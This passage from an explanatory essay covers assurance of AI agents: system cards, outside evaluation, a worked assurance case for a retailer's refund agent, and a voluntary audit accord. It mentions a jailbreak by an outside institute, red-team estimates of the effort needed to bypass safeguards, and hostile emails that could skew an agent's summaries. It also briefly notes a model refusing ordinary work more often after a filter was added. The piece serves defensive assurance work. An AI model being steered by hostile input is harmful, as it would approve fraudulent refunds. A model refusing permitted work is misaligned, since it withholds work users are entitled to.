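Some cards include outsiders' work. The card for Claude Fable 5, for example, reported the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum describes how third parties can help developers test whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outside evaluators can confirm that the developer's methods measure what they should and vouch that the findings are robust.

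None of this tests the model with the retailer's own tools and system prompt. AIUC says provider certificates and system cards "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use of a model has suitable controls. An AIUC certificate for someone else's agent doesn't demonstrate this by itself either.

System cards also go out of date. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it had added a filter that didn't exist when the original card was written. A company that had read only that card might have wondered why the model was refusing ordinary work more often.

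### An assurance case for refunds

An assurance case is meant to show customers and auditors what to conclude from test reports, which the reports alone don't make clear. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one, so readers can challenge a specific part of the argument.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, published a worked example for jailbreaks, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In it, a hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer puts this estimate into a mathematical model of how much the extra effort would deter misuse, and keeps updating the result after release so that it can respond if the risk rises.

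The retailer's case can be much shorter. Suppose its refund tool now checks each order against the policy and sends claims about damaged goods to staff. The retailer claims it will lose less than £1,000 a month for the next three months to damage claims and other refunds that its policy excludes. The claim covers only the current model version, prompts, tools and refund limit. All the results below are invented.

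| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool blocks every request that breaks a rule it can check | A code review, and 40 hostile requests sent straight to the tool, all blocked | The order records are correct |
| Staff reject 90% of false claims about damaged goods | Staff rejected 18 of 20 false claims in an exercise | Staff are as careful in an ordinary week |
| Fraudsters send no more than 100 false claims a month, worth £60 each on average | Last year's refund records | Next month's fraudsters will behave like last year's |
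| The agent in use is the one that the team tested | The deployment log and the nightly regression test | The nightly test would reveal a change in the model |

If all four sub-claims are true, staff will wrongly approve about ten claims a month, and the retailer will lose about £600. The head of customer service has agreed to accept this residual risk.

The first sub-claim is fairly well supported because the tool's rules are ordinary code, although the tests may have missed an unusual case. The fourth is adequately supported because the retailer repeats the test every night. A small change in the model might go unnoticed for a while, but the refund tool would still enforce its rules.

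The second sub-claim rests on too little evidence. If staff wrongly approved 2 of 20 false claims, the 95% upper bound on their error rate is about 28%. At that rate, 100 false claims a month would cost the retailer £1,680, well above the limit in the main claim. The retailer could fix this with a larger exercise. If staff wrongly approved 20 of 200 false claims, the upper bound would fall to about 14% and the monthly loss to under £900.

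More testing wouldn't make the exercise realistic, though, because staff knew it would take place that month. The exercise also has to show them the same screen they use at work. If the agent summarizes each email for staff, a hostile email may be able to influence the summary, and a test that showed staff the original emails would miss this.

The third sub-claim is the weakest. Last year's records include only the fraud that somebody noticed, and they come from a time when fewer people had thought about how to fool a shop's AI agent. If somebody posts a convincing story on a forum and false claims rise to 1,000 a month, the retailer will lose about £6,000 a month even if staff still reject 90% of them. No red-team exercise can rule this out. A red team can estimate how hard an attack is, but estimates of how many people will try it and how persistent they will be have to come from other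 sources. The case by Clymer and colleagues has the same difficulty.

The retailer has two reasonable ways to repair the argument. It could pay for damaged goods only after the customer has sent them back, which would make fraud much harder but annoy people who have to post a broken kettle. Or it could make the claim conditional by promising to pause these refunds whenever damage claims rise well above normal. This is similar to the continuous monitoring in Clymer and colleagues' example. The estimate may still be wrong, but the pause would limit how long the retailer went on losing money.

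The bookshops can't adopt the retailer's case as it stands, because they have different staff, different prices and possibly more determined fraudsters. But they can copy the table and cross out the evidence that doesn't apply to them. They should be able to keep most of the first row if they use the same refund tool and policy, but they would have to start again on the second and third rows.

An assurance case can also mislead. A neat table may make a weak argument look stronger than it is, and the people who write the case usually want the product to go on sale. Someone outside the team should therefore have the job of challenging it, and enough time to do so before the launch. The Cloud Security Alliance also advises companies to set up procedures to preserve evidence. Without the original logs, a critic can question the retailer's argument but can't check whether staff rejected 18 of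 the 20 claims.

### Voluntary audits and the record so far

The largest developers have also promised to let outsiders examine them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

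An external auditor could still be useful if the company provides its logs, lets the auditor choose the samples and publishes the findings. If the company chooses what the auditor sees, customers will learn little. The accord also concerns the companies that build the most powerful models and the chips they run on, and it doesn't require anyone to examine a shop's refund agent.

No public study appears to have compared the number of security incidents at certified and uncertified AI systems. AIUC-1 is probably too new for one, since its first auditor started only in February 2026. HITRUST has reported that fewer than 1% of the environments it certified had a breach in 2024, but that figure is about ordinary IT systems, relies on companies to report their own breaches, and lacks a comparison with similar uncertified companies. Companies that pay for certification may already be more careful,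 in which case they would have had fewer breaches anyway.

Insurance could eventually provide better evidence, because insurers learn about losses that companies would prefer to keep quiet and know which customers held a certificate at the time. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses, including which control prevented or limited a loss. If AIUC published its insurance claims in that form, alongside earlier test results for the same agents, outsiders could begin to check whether agents that do well in its tests later cause fewer losses.
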